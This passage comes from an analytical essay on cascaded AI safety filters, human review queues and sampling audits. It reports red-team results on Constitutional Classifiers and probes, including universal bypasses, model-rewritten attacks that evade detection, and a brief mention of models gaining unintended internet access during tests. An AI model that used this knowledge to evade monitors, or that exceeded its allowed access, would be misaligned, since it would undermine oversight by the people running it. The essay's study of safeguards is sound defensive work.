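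Errors that add up across layers are easier to budget for. A cascade's miss rate can't exceed the sum of its stages' miss rates, here 5%, however the errors are related. Likewise, when any layer can block an output, the false positive rate can't exceed the sum of the layers' rates. An operator can therefore divide a total error limit among the layers. For errors that multiply, the operator has to test the assembled system, because testing the layers separately can't show how often they make errors on the same outputs.

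Overlapping errors can add many false positives while barely changing each layer's own rate. Suppose the first stage flags 90% of the vetted biologists' 10,000 acceptable exchanges a day and the second confirms half of those, producing 4,500 false positives. If all other traffic keeps the original rates and errors there remain independent, the service's total rises to about 9,500 false positives a day, nearly twice as many as before. Across all traffic, however, the first stage's false positive rate rises only from 5% to 5.1%, and the second's from 1% to 1.05%.

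Layers may also depend on the same surrounding software. Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could create ways around their safeguards no matter how good the classifiers were.

A cascade can miss new kinds of attack even if its layers' errors overlap little on familiar test data. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade that starts with simple classifiers based on word and character frequencies and ends with a small neural language model. On attacks from the same sources as the training data, the errors of one simple classifier and the neural model overlapped by only 23%. On attacks from new sources, the simple classifiers confidently judged 72% to be harmless, so the cascade would not escalate them and a better neural model would not help catch them. Sending 20% of the unfamiliar prompts to the neural model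 raised F1 only from 0.435 to 0.573.

### Constitutional Classifiers, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers of 2025 filtered the request and the reply separately, so an attacker had to get past both filters. According to Anthropic, the filters cut the success rate of bypass attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, and participants in a bug bounty found one universal bypass.

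Cunningham and colleagues developed the successor in stages, beginning with the single filter that reads the request and reply together. They then put a smaller filter in front of it, which uses about a third as much compute as the updated main filter. Because the smaller filter only escalates exchanges to the main one, they could set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. The formula gives 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units of compute per exchange, so the smaller filter accounts for about 77% of the total, as the paper also reports.

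This cascade needed 5.4 times less computing than the single filter. The cascade itself accounts for less than half of that reduction, because updating the main filter had already cut computing threefold.

The first stage still accounted for most of the remaining computation, so the next reduction had to come from a screen that needed less. Cunningham and colleagues used a linear activation probe. While a language model writes, it computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. This takes almost no extra computation because the model has already computed the activations. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, the probe needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

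Because the training labels apply to whole exchanges, training gives the most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then score a harmless opening as harmless without penalty.

The best probe let about 1.4% of attacks succeed on about 7,000 exchanges collected from human testers. It did nearly as well as a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

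In the final system, the probe screens every exchange as the model writes. If its score passes a threshold, the classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too. The classifier has no veto, because the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Both scores are logits, the logarithm of the odds that the exchange is harmful, so a score of 0 means even odds. In an invented example, the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0.5. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier −2, the final score is 0.75 and the system blocks the exchange. If the probe gives −1 and the classifier 4, the final score is 1.25 and the system also blocks, provided that the probe's score was high enough to escalate the exchange. A rule requiring both scores to exceed 0.5 would block neither exchange. Weighted averaging lets strong evidence from one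 layer outweigh mild doubt in the other, so it blocks more exchanges than a rule requiring both layers to flag them, but fewer than a rule that blocks when either layer does.

Averaging helps most when the layers make different errors. On the testers' exchanges, the scores of the probe and the classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, although all were trained on similar data. The probe and classifier together also stopped more attacks than the two classifiers together. Cunningham and colleagues chose each pair's weights on the same data they used for the comparison, which makes the results look better than they should, but equal weights did nearly as well for the probe and classifier.

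The system then ran for a month as a shadow deployment, scoring real traffic without acting on it. The traffic came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, not from Fable 5, whose filters cover more subjects. Between December 1, 2025 and January 1, 2026, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%. So about one in 110 escalated exchanges ended in a flag, close to the one in 100 in the invented cascade.

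The 0.05% is a flag rate, so it includes both correct flags and false positives, and it does not measure misses. The paper does not report what share of the flags were correct.

Anthropic describes the result as an 87% drop in the refusal rate, from 0.38% with the original system to 0.05%. Cunningham and colleagues also rebuilt the 2025 design with their own training, and that version refused only 0.073% of production queries, which makes the drop 32%. The single filter and the first cascade refused fewer queries than the final system, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

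These rates come from different periods and different traffic, so small differences between them mean little. Cunningham and colleagues set both the rebuilt 2025 design and the single filter to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but on production traffic one refused almost twice as many queries as the other.

### What the test attacks establish

To measure robustness, Cunningham and colleagues paid outside testers to try to get eight prohibited questions answered. They counted a method as a high-risk finding if it got answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The next table adds 95% intervals, calculated here assuming that findings occur independently at a constant rate.

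| System | Computing, relative to the rebuilt 2025 design | Production queries refused | High-risk findings | Attempts | Findings per million attempts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 design | 100% | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| Single exchange filter | 150% | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) |
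| Final system with probe | 3.5% | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

The discovery rate falls from 18.7 to 5.1 per million, but all four intervals overlap. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, so a direct comparison is better. If the rebuilt 2025 design and the final system were equally robust, their 14 findings would tend to divide in proportion to the attempts, and the final system would have one or none of them about 15% of the time. The same calculation gives about 25% for the single filter against the rebuilt design and 11% for the two-stage cascade. None of these improvements is statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

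The evidence that the probe made the system more robust than the two-stage cascade is even weaker. Testers made one finding in 198,000 attempts, whereas the cascade's discovery rate would have produced 1.7 on average. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 8.8 to 5.1 findings per million attempts, they would need roughly 8 million attempts on each system.

The best-supported improvement comes from judging the whole exchange. The three systems that do this had 8 findings in 993,000 attempts combined, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the rebuilt 2025 design. If the two groups were equally robust, a split at least this favourable to the three systems would occur about 4% of the time. This is suggestive, but grouping results after seeing them tends to make the evidence look stronger than it is.

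The intervals also don't account for differences between the tests. The rebuilt design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, the next two systems guarded Claude Opus 4, and the final one guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the change of model matters much, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. But before testing the two-stage cascade, they also replaced four of the eight questions, gave testers sample questions and grading guides, and raised the top reward to $35,000. Some of these changes would make testers more effective. One skilled person can also produce several related findings, which makes the true uncertainty wider than the intervals.

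The final system needs about one-fortieth as much computing as the single exchange filter, a saving far too large to be due to chance in testing. The counts show no accompanying loss of robustness, but they are too small to rule one out.

The hours testers spent don't clearly show which system is harder to bypass either. Testers found four universal bypasses of the rebuilt 2025 design, reporting an average of 27 hours for each, and one of the single filter after 100 hours. Within the bounty, they found none for the two later systems. Outside the bounty, expert testers found universal bypasses of the two-stage cascade using automated tools and substantial effort, so a count of zero may only reflect who did the testing.

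The final system's single high-risk finding came after an estimated 1,736 hours by all testers, but the person who made it reported 30 hours. The invented budget required that a reliable bypass take at least 1,000 hours of skilled effort. If this finding counted as a reliable bypass, the system would pass by total hours per finding but fail by the successful tester's hours, so anyone setting an effort limit has to specify which measure applies.

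### Two thresholds in Google's probes

Anthropic's cascades block content only after a second stage has checked it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a different rule for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe scores the request without reading the reply, and the score is compared with two thresholds. Requests that score below the lower threshold pass, and those above the upper threshold are immediately classified as attacks. A general-purpose language model with written instructions classifies the requests in between.

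False positives can now come from the probe alone or from the language model. Suppose the probe puts 0.01% of acceptable requests above the upper threshold and 10% between the thresholds, and the language model wrongly flags 0.4% of that 10%. The total false positive rate is 0.01% + 0.04%, or 0.05%. The upper threshold reduces calls to the language model, but no later check corrects the probe's errors on the requests it scores highest.

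To choose thresholds, Kramár and colleagues gave a weight of 50 to the false positive rate on ordinary traffic, 5 to the miss rate, and 2 to the false positive rate on harmless cybersecurity questions. These weights apply to rates rather than individual errors, so the trade-off they imply between one false positive and one miss depends on how common attacks are. On the invented service, one false positive is a ten-millionth of the acceptable traffic and one miss is a hundredth of the withheld category. One miss would therefore count as much as 10,000 false positives on ordinary traffic, even though the false positive rate has ten times the weight of the miss rate.

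The probe and the language model had different weaknesses:

| Error on test data | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cybersecurity questions flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks rewritten by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A cascade that sent about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash did slightly better than running Flash on every request. The error bars were wide and most overlapped, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

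The more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of cost. On its own, it flagged fewer harmless prompts than Flash but missed more attacks, including 16% of the short ones. An operator who chooses a second-stage model for its general ability may therefore pay more for a worse cascade.

### A topic filter followed by a reasoning monitor

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a cascade in which fast classifiers first do an easier task, deciding only whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a language model trained to reason about safety rules classifies the reply using a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

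A topic is easier to recognise than an intention, so the first stage can probably have high recall. But it gives people who work in those fields little protection from false positives, because nearly everything a biologist asks is about biology and therefore reaches the reasoning model. The reasoning model would have to meet the invented budget's 2% limit on false positives for vetted biologists almost on its own.

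OpenAI uses both combining rules. Several topic classifiers run in the first stage, some on the model's activations, and a flag from any one is enough to escalate. A false alarm at this stage only wastes some computing. Blocking a reply, which affects the user, requires confirmation from the reasoning model. For some higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that pause the reply while a separate check is run for harmful content.

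The model's own refusals work alongside this cascade, and either can withhold an answer. OpenAI trains the refusals for biology separately from the classifiers "to decorrelate our safeguards". This is sensible because a harmful answer gets through only if both layers miss it, which happens more often when their errors overlap. False positives still accumulate. In OpenAI's tests without the monitors, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of harmless biology prompts, and adding a monitor can only increase the share of harmless prompts that go unanswered.

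OpenAI tests its monitors on deliberately difficult material, including borderline cases from real traffic, cases from its investigators and synthetic examples. Recall on this material may be lower than recall on ordinary violations. It also isn't comparable to Anthropic's count of findings per attempt, which measures how often determined people succeed.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested Astra and its safeguards together. The safeguarded model failed to refuse 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, about half the 33.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, it refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. SecureBio counted both blocks and answers that avoided the question as refusals, so the results don't show which layer caused the change.

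### When most traffic reaches the second stage

The probes at Anthropic and Google escalated 5.5% and 8% of their traffic. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, needed to escalate a much larger share. Their first stage, a classifier with 147 million parameters, passes an exchange to YuFeng-XGuard, a safety model with 8 billion, whenever its confidence in its decision falls below a threshold. They tested it on PolyGuard, a multilingual set of prompts and replies.

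| Arrangement | Prompts escalated | F1, prompts | Replies escalated | F1, replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier alone | 0% | 66.2 | 0% | 49.1 |
| Cascade, confidence threshold 0.95 | 43% | 77.4 | 35% | 65.0 |
| Cascade, confidence threshold 0.99 | 62% | 81.1 | 58% | 70.2 |
| Large model alone | 100% | 85.8 | 100% | 79.2 |

Even when the small classifier kept only decisions it made with at least 99% confidence, the cascade scored 9 points below the large model on replies. The remaining gap comes from cases in which the small classifier was confident but the large model would have done better. Escalating doubtful cases doesn't correct these mistakes, as was also true of the word-frequency classifiers.

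At this rate of escalation, the saving can disappear. In Minko and colleagues' timings for single requests, the small classifier takes 0.020 seconds and the large model 0.051, so the cascade breaks even when 1 − 0.020/0.051, or 61%, of prompts are escalated. At 62%, it takes slightly longer on average than the large model alone and is less accurate. At 43%, it saves about 18% of the time. The small classifier is much faster when it processes many requests together, so a busy service might save more, but the paper doesn't report a comparable speed for the large model.

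Ordinary traffic would probably need less escalation than PolyGuard, because most of it is plainly harmless. An operator should therefore measure the escalation rate on its own traffic before counting on a saving, especially if the final stage is a person, whose time costs far more than running any classifier.

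## What can human reviewers add?

A person at the end of a cascade can read a whole conversation and weigh its context. But people take minutes where software takes a fraction of a second, and they also make mistakes. Whether human review is worth the delay and errors depends on which task the reviewers do.

### Where people can act

A reviewer could decide, while the user waits, whether to release a reply that the filter has held. Afterward, reviewers can examine flagged exchanges, hear appeals, investigate accounts, and label examples to train or test the filter.

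Human review is usually too slow for live conversation. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each of the invented filter's 5,095 flags a day, the user waits at least three minutes for something a fallback model could answer in seconds. The flags would also keep an average of 10.6 reviewers busy around the clock. If flags arrive at random at a steady average rate, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait before review starts of about seven minutes with 11 reviewers on duty and about 13 seconds with 14. Extra staff can nearly eliminate this wait, but each review still takes three minutes. Live review therefore suits work that nobody is waiting for, such as a long report that an AI agent prepares overnight.

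According to OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, filters first block a biology reply that looks unsafe, then automated systems review it, and people examine the case when needed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff read the flagged activity with the surrounding conversation and look for patterns over time. They then dismiss the case, escalate it or find a violation, which can lead to a ban.

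Appeals give staff information that the exchange did not contain. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* explains that users can contest an enforcement decision by email, and that staff may reassess the decision in light of anything the user adds. For example, a virologist could say where she works.

No user is waiting for the labels, so people can take longer and compare their answers. A developer can also limit human labelling to a small reference set. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Manickavasagam, 2026) uses a language model to label most of the material and checks the model against a gold set, a collection of cases with trusted labels.

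### How many flags a team can read

At three minutes each, 5,095 flags take about 255 hours to review. A reviewer with six productive hours a day can decide 120 cases, so clearing the queue takes about 42 reviewers every day. With a five-day working week, that means employing about 59 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

A large company could afford this, but only because software has already cleared most of the traffic. The first stage of the invented cascade escalates about 500,000 exchanges a day, so replacing the second stage with people would take more than 4,000 reviewers.

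Anthropic searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts, mostly from internal testing and training, for cases in which models had unintended internet access during tests. The first stage flagged 9.2 million. At three minutes each, reading those would have taken 460,000 hours, or about 300 people for a year, so Anthropic had Claude review them instead. Claude found the four incidents that the company already knew about. This is a useful check, but it doesn't show how many unknown incidents Claude may have missed.

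### Ranking the queue

A smaller team can still find most of the violations if it reads the highest-scoring flags first. The next table uses the invented thresholds from earlier.

| Filter score | Flags a day | Violations among them | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.8 | 580 | 80 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 4,515 | 15 | 37.6 |
| All flags | 5,095 | 95 | 42.5 |

Five reviewers can read every flag above 0.8 and see 80 of the 95 violations. If they read the same number of flags at random, they would see about 11.

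Severity can change the order in which reviewers should read flagged exchanges. A flagged exchange that scores above 0.8 has about a 14% chance of being a violation, compared with 0.33% for one that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. In the invented budget, a serious miss counts 100 times as much as a minor one. Reviewers should therefore read a lower-scoring exchange about something hard to find elsewhere (0.33% × 100 = 0.33) before a higher-scoring one about something easy to find (14% × 1 = 0.14).

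A team that wants to undo false positives should start with the cases where users got no answer. In the invented budget, these cases make up 500 of the 5,000 false positives but 36% of the weighted harm.

*QUEST* (2021), a simulator for moderation queues, sends a post to a human reviewer depending on its type of content, its view count and whether the classifier's score is below a threshold. Operators can simulate a new threshold to see how many review jobs it would add before adopting it. A private chat has no view count, so an AI developer might use the account's recent history instead.

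Reviewers can also save time by grouping similar cases, as *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) recommends for near-duplicate posts. Grouping should work well against people who send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt. If 1,000 of the flags in the invented example came from ten such campaigns, reading one flag from each would save almost 50 hours a day.

### How often trained people are wrong

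Annotators and clinicians in the studies described earlier agreed on roughly three-quarters of safety labels. If two reviewers answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with accuracy a, they agree with probability a² + (1 − a)², the chance that both are right or both are wrong. Agreement of 75% then implies an accuracy of about 85%.

A reviewer who is right 85% of the time isn't accurate enough for the invented queue. They would confirm 81 of the 95 violations but also about 730 of the 5,000 acceptable exchanges, so only one in ten confirmed blocks would be right. If reviewers could release what they cleared, they would also let out 14 violations a day, raising the service's misses from 5 to 19. Reviewers would probably do better on plainly harmless questions about blood tests, since the labelling studies included many borderline cases. Even so, a human verdict is evidence and may be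 wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore use separate notation for counted facts, such as the number of removals, and for audit results, which they treat as fallible judgments.

### Missing what rarely appears

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have studied it mostly in visual search, where someone looks for an object in an image. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites studies in which untrained searchers missed 40% or more of targets when targets appeared in at most 10% of images.

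Training doesn't remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that radiologists and US airport screeners are susceptible to it. According to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, only three or four of every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America have the disease.

In the invented queue, 1.9% of flags are violations, which is close to the rate in the rarer condition of Wolfe's experiment. Reviewers would wrongly clear about 28 of the 95 violations at a 30% miss rate, compared with about 7 at a 7% miss rate. But none of these experiments used chat transcripts, and reading a short exchange is a different task from searching an X-ray, so reviewers could miss far fewer.

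Whether the effect carries over to text depends partly on its cause. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a motor bias, in which people get used to pressing "absent" and press it too quickly. A reviewer who clicks "dismiss" 50 times for every violation could develop the same habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention, which can also occur during reading. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse shifts in the criterion, meaning how much evidence a person wants before reporting a target. If reviewers raise their criterion, they miss more violations but also wrongly confirm fewer harmless exchanges as violations.

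### Deferring to the machine

Reviewers may also agree with the filter because they see its decision before making their own. Everything in the queue arrives as a suspected violation, and the screen may also show a suggested label. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which describes how people and language models can label text together, cites research suggesting that a model's suggestions can anchor a person's judgment.

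Suppose a reviewer accepts the flag without thought in 20% of cases and is right 85% of the time in the rest. The reviewer then wrongly confirms flags on about 1,590 acceptable exchanges a day instead of 730, but wrongly clears 11 violations instead of 14. Deferring to flags makes reviewers confirm more of them, but reviewers also tend to dismiss flags when violations are rare. An operator can't predict which effect will be larger and has to measure it.

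*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) uses a design that an operator could copy. It takes 200 quotes from each of two text collections, and five people label each quote without help. Others label the quotes with a model's suggestions on the screen, in one of three formats. One lists "suggested tags", another says that the tags come from AI, and the most forceful highlights the suggested label in colour. Comparing the results with the unaided labels shows how much the suggestions change people's labels. In a review queue, the operator would also have to mix in unflagged exchanges, because otherwise an exchange's presence would reveal the filter's decision.

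Hiding the model's suggestions altogether would waste useful information. In *WhoSaidIt*, the model spotted examples that annotators had overlooked while working through more than 10,000 cases. The annotators recorded their own judgment before seeing the model's, and an expert settled disagreements. This order keeps the human judgment independent and still uses the model to catch omissions.

### Which remedies work

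*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways Wolfe and colleagues tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect. These included having people search in pairs, slowing their responses and mixing in common targets. Detection of rare targets improved only when the researchers inserted short bursts with many targets and told people how they had done, but this also produced more false alarms.

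Incentives may help a little. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better with unequal rewards than with equal ones, but how often a target appeared affected detection more than its reward did. Motivation and false feedback also reduced the effect in one study, but reviewers would probably stop trusting an employer once they found out its feedback was false.

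Seeded items, which are cases with a known answer, can test reviewers and make violations less rare. Raising the share of violations in the invented queue from 1.9% to 10% takes about 460 seeded violations, or 23 hours of extra reading a day. Reaching 50% takes about 4,900 and nearly doubles the work. Far fewer are needed if the flags are ranked by score and reviewers read only the top 580. Adding 420 seeded violations to those flags brings the share to 50%, and about eight reviewers could read all 1,000 items.

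*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting seeded cases did not improve sensitivity, the medical term for recall, over having two people read each image. Seeded cases can still be useful as a test. If a reviewer misses 30 of 200 seeded violations, the true miss rate on such cases is probably between 11% and 21%. The test should also include harmless items, or a reviewer who marks everything as a violation will get a perfect score. Reviewers must not be able to recognise the seeded cases, or they will read those more carefully than the rest.

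In blind second review, another person judges the case without seeing the first verdict. Its effect depends on how the operator combines the two verdicts, as with layers of software filters. The figures below assume that reviewers are right 85% of the time and err independently.

| Rule for confirming a block | Violations confirmed | Acceptable exchanges confirmed | Confirmed blocks that are right |
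|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 81 | 730 | 10% |
| Both reviewers must confirm | 69 | 110 | 39% |
| Either reviewer may confirm | 93 | 1,360 | 6% |

Requiring two reviewers to confirm a case suits serious steps against a user. The second review covers only the 810 or so cases confirmed in the first, and takes seven more reviewers. Letting either reviewer's confirmation suffice suits decisions about releasing dangerous content, but then a second person has to read everything the first cleared. Reviewers who learned from the same guide will share some mistakes, so adding a second reviewer helps less than if their mistakes were independent.

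Specialists can judge questions that a general reviewer can't, such as whether a reply about a toxin is accurate enough to help a poisoner. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* investigation of apparently real requests from summer 2025. Scientists and defence experts later checked how accurate and helpful ChatGPT's answers were. If general reviewers passed 5% of the invented flags to specialists who took 20 minutes over each, the operator would need about 14 specialists a day. Few people have this expertise, so the shortage of specialists may limit review more than the total number of flags does.

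There is less direct evidence for rotation. If reviewers miss violations mostly because their attention wanders, shorter spells in the queue should help, and they could alternate between the queue and labelling work in which violations are common. An operator could test this by comparing miss rates on seeded items early and late in a shift.

### When to pass a case to a person

An operator shouldn't assume that a human decision is better than the filter's. Let *p* be the probability that a blocked exchange is a violation, *u* the share of violations that reviewers wrongly clear, and *v* the share of acceptable exchanges that they wrongly confirm. Leaving aside the reviewers' time, letting them release blocked exchanges reduces the expected harm only if

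(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) × c_FP > *p* × *u* × c_FN,

where c_FP and c_FN are again the costs of a false positive and a miss. For flags between 0.5 and 0.8, *p* is 0.33%. If *u* and *v* are both 15%, letting reviewers release these exchanges helps only when a miss is less than about 1,750 times as bad as a false positive. An operator who thinks a miss is 10,000 times as bad should keep the exchanges blocked unless reviewers wrongly clear fewer than about 3% of violations. For biological weapons, reviewers may do more good by finding errors in the rules or the classifier than by overturning single blocks. In a category where a miss is only 100 times as bad, they can release much more.

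Human reviewers also need to be compared with one another. At OpenAI, staff agreed that some threats of violence were worrying but disagreed about what to do. According to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which relays *Wall Street Journal* reporting, staff from several departments met in the summer of 2025 to work out criteria from about ten cases. Investigators wanted to tell the police far more often than the usual 15 to 30 times a year. The legal team wanted more privacy for users, and the company noted that an unannounced police visit can distress a young person and their family. Better training can't settle that dispute, because it is about how to weigh privacy against safety.

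Harrison Dupré recounts in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post* that in June 2025, automated tools flagged an account's descriptions of gun violence, and several human reviewers urged OpenAI's leaders to alert local officials. The leaders declined and closed the account, and the user opened another. In February 2026, that user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings, but OpenAI has since said that it would refer such an account today.

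### What developers disclose

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) describes an OpenAI post of October 30, 2026, that reported over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. At that pace the company would make over 800 a year, at least 27 times the earlier figure of 15 to 30. Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI gave no baseline. The earlier figure comes from unnamed people and may count something different. OpenAI also gave no breakdown by outcome, so the increase could reflect better detection, a lower bar for referral or more threats. OpenAI plans to publish its first report on community safety in early 2027.

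Other disclosures give little information about the reviewers. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the US clearinghouse for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 700 a day, but not how many of them a person checked. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* mentions "human oversight" but gives no number of reviewers or error rate; the figures are in separate data files.

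Review reduces users' privacy, and most of the users affected have done nothing wrong. If staff read every flagged exchange in the invented example, they read about 53 acceptable exchanges for every violation, or about six if they read only those scoring above 0.8. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no staff can read the conversations it retains under that policy. When its systems flag something, a small set of approved reviewers can open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

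Developers also employ people to read ordinary conversations to improve their models. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors for this work, called Project Lily. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* notes that the project is separate from safety checks, but the project shows how hard it is to protect privacy when people read chats. According to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, software first removes names and contact details, but OpenAI admits that the software can miss unusual identifying information, especially in short conversations. Reviewers also see a summary of the user's past chats, which may include a location. Safety reviewers have a stronger reason to see this context, and removing it would make some decisions worse, because intent often shows only across several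 conversations.

Many users probably don't know that anyone might read their chats. OpenAI's setting that permits review for model improvement is on by default for individual accounts. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that under a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court, the company that collects the data must tell users.

The work can also harm the people who do it. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* lists licensed counsellors, group therapy and applicant screening among the measures that operators may provide, but providing them doesn't show that they are enough. Ranking and seeding help reviewers find violations but also expose them to more disturbing material. A reviewer sees about two violations a day in the unranked queue (one in 54 cases), about 17 among the highest-scoring flags (one in seven), and 60 when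 enough items are seeded to make half the cases violations.

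## How can sampling show what the filter got wrong?

Auditors estimate a filter's errors by labelling a random sample of its decisions against the policy and calculating how many errors the rest of the traffic could contain. An operator needs two separate audits, one of blocked exchanges to find false positives and one of passed exchanges to find misses. The second takes much more labelling because misses are so rare.

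### Sampling blocked exchanges

The hypothetical filter blocks about 5,095 exchanges a day. Suppose auditors label a random 400 of them, which takes 20 hours at three minutes each, and find that 8 belong to the withheld category. The 95% confidence interval for precision is then 0.9% to 3.9%, so between about 4,900 and 5,050 of the day's blocks were false positives. This false-positive estimate has a small relative error because the log records the total number of blocks and nearly all of them are wrong. The same sample gives only a rough estimate of the correct blocks, from about 45 to 200 a day.

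A small group of users needs its own sample. If vetted biologists received 200 of the day's blocks, a random sample of 400 blocks would include only about 16 of theirs.

Auditors learn nothing about misses from labeling blocked exchanges, however many they label, and they can easily mistake high precision for high recall. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, describe a 1985 study in which lawyers and paralegals searched documents about a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant ones. On average, 79% of the documents they retrieved were relevant, but they had found only 20% of all the relevant documents.

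### Sampling passed exchanges

Suppose auditors label 3,000 passed exchanges and find no violations. If a share *q* of all passed exchanges are violations, a random sample of *n* contains none with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. The exact, or Clopper-Pearson, upper bound is the largest *q* that would still give a result this good at least 5% of the time. For a sample with no violations, this bound is

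1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or approximately 3/*n*.

If a random sample of n exchanges contains no misses, the rule of three puts the 95% upper bound on the miss rate at about 3/n. For 3,000 exchanges, that is 0.1%. The hypothetical filter passes nearly ten million exchanges a day, so a sample with no misses is consistent with up to about 10,000 misses a day, even though the true number is 5.

The bound rises to about 15,800 misses a day if the sample contains one violation and about 21,000 if it contains two. The bound is "exact" because it is calculated from exact binomial probabilities, so it holds with at least 95% confidence at any sample size. The actual confidence is often higher, which makes the bound somewhat cautious.

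Auditors would have to label some 3 million exchanges, about 150,000 hours of work, without finding a violation to bound misses at 10 a day, or one in a million passed exchanges. The invented filter would usually fail this audit even though it misses only one exchange in two million, half that limit. A sample of 3 million spread over a quarter would contain 1.5 misses on average, and no misses only 22% of the time. The audit would need nearly 20 million labels for the filter to pass four times out of five.

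Almost any filter would pass an audit based on a small sample, which is a worse problem than imprecision. If the filter were switched off and all 100 violations a day got through, a random sample of 3,000 exchanges would still contain none of them 97% of the time.

### What an audit can certify

*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) works out how much of this cost is unavoidable. It covers any software that selects some items for review and discards the rest, such as a search tool for legal documents. For a filter, the blocked exchanges are the selected items and the passed exchanges are the discarded ones.

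Auditors provably can't bound the number of violations a filter missed by labeling only the exchanges it blocked. Two services could block identical exchanges while one passes only acceptable exchanges and the other passes only violations. The auditors would get the same labels from both, so they couldn't work out which service they were auditing.

They also prove a minimum for the number of passed exchanges to label. Suppose an audit must rule out *m* or more misses among *N* passed exchanges. Let δ be its chance of wrongly clearing a filter that has that many, and β its chance of failing to clear a filter with no misses at all. When there are no misses, the audit has to label on average at least

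(1 − β − δ) × *N* / *m*

passed exchanges. To rule out more than 10 misses in one day of the invented traffic, with δ at 5% and β at 20%, the minimum is about 680,000. A simple random sample from a single day needs about 2.4 million, somewhat fewer than the rule of three suggests because it uses up a quarter of the pool. A cleverer choice of exchanges could therefore cut the work by a factor of 3.5 at most. The proof covers every audit that makes no assumption about where the misses are, so a much cheaper audit has to assume something.

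The paper gives exact bounds for several sampling designs:

| What auditors label | What the result bounds |
|---|---|
| Passed exchanges, drawn independently at random | The share of all traffic that consists of misses |
| Passed exchanges, drawn without repeats from a fixed set such as one day's traffic | The number of misses in that set |
| Separate random samples of passed and blocked exchanges | Recall, from below |
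| A random sample of all traffic | The share of all traffic that consists of misses |
| A random sample of violations | The miss rate |
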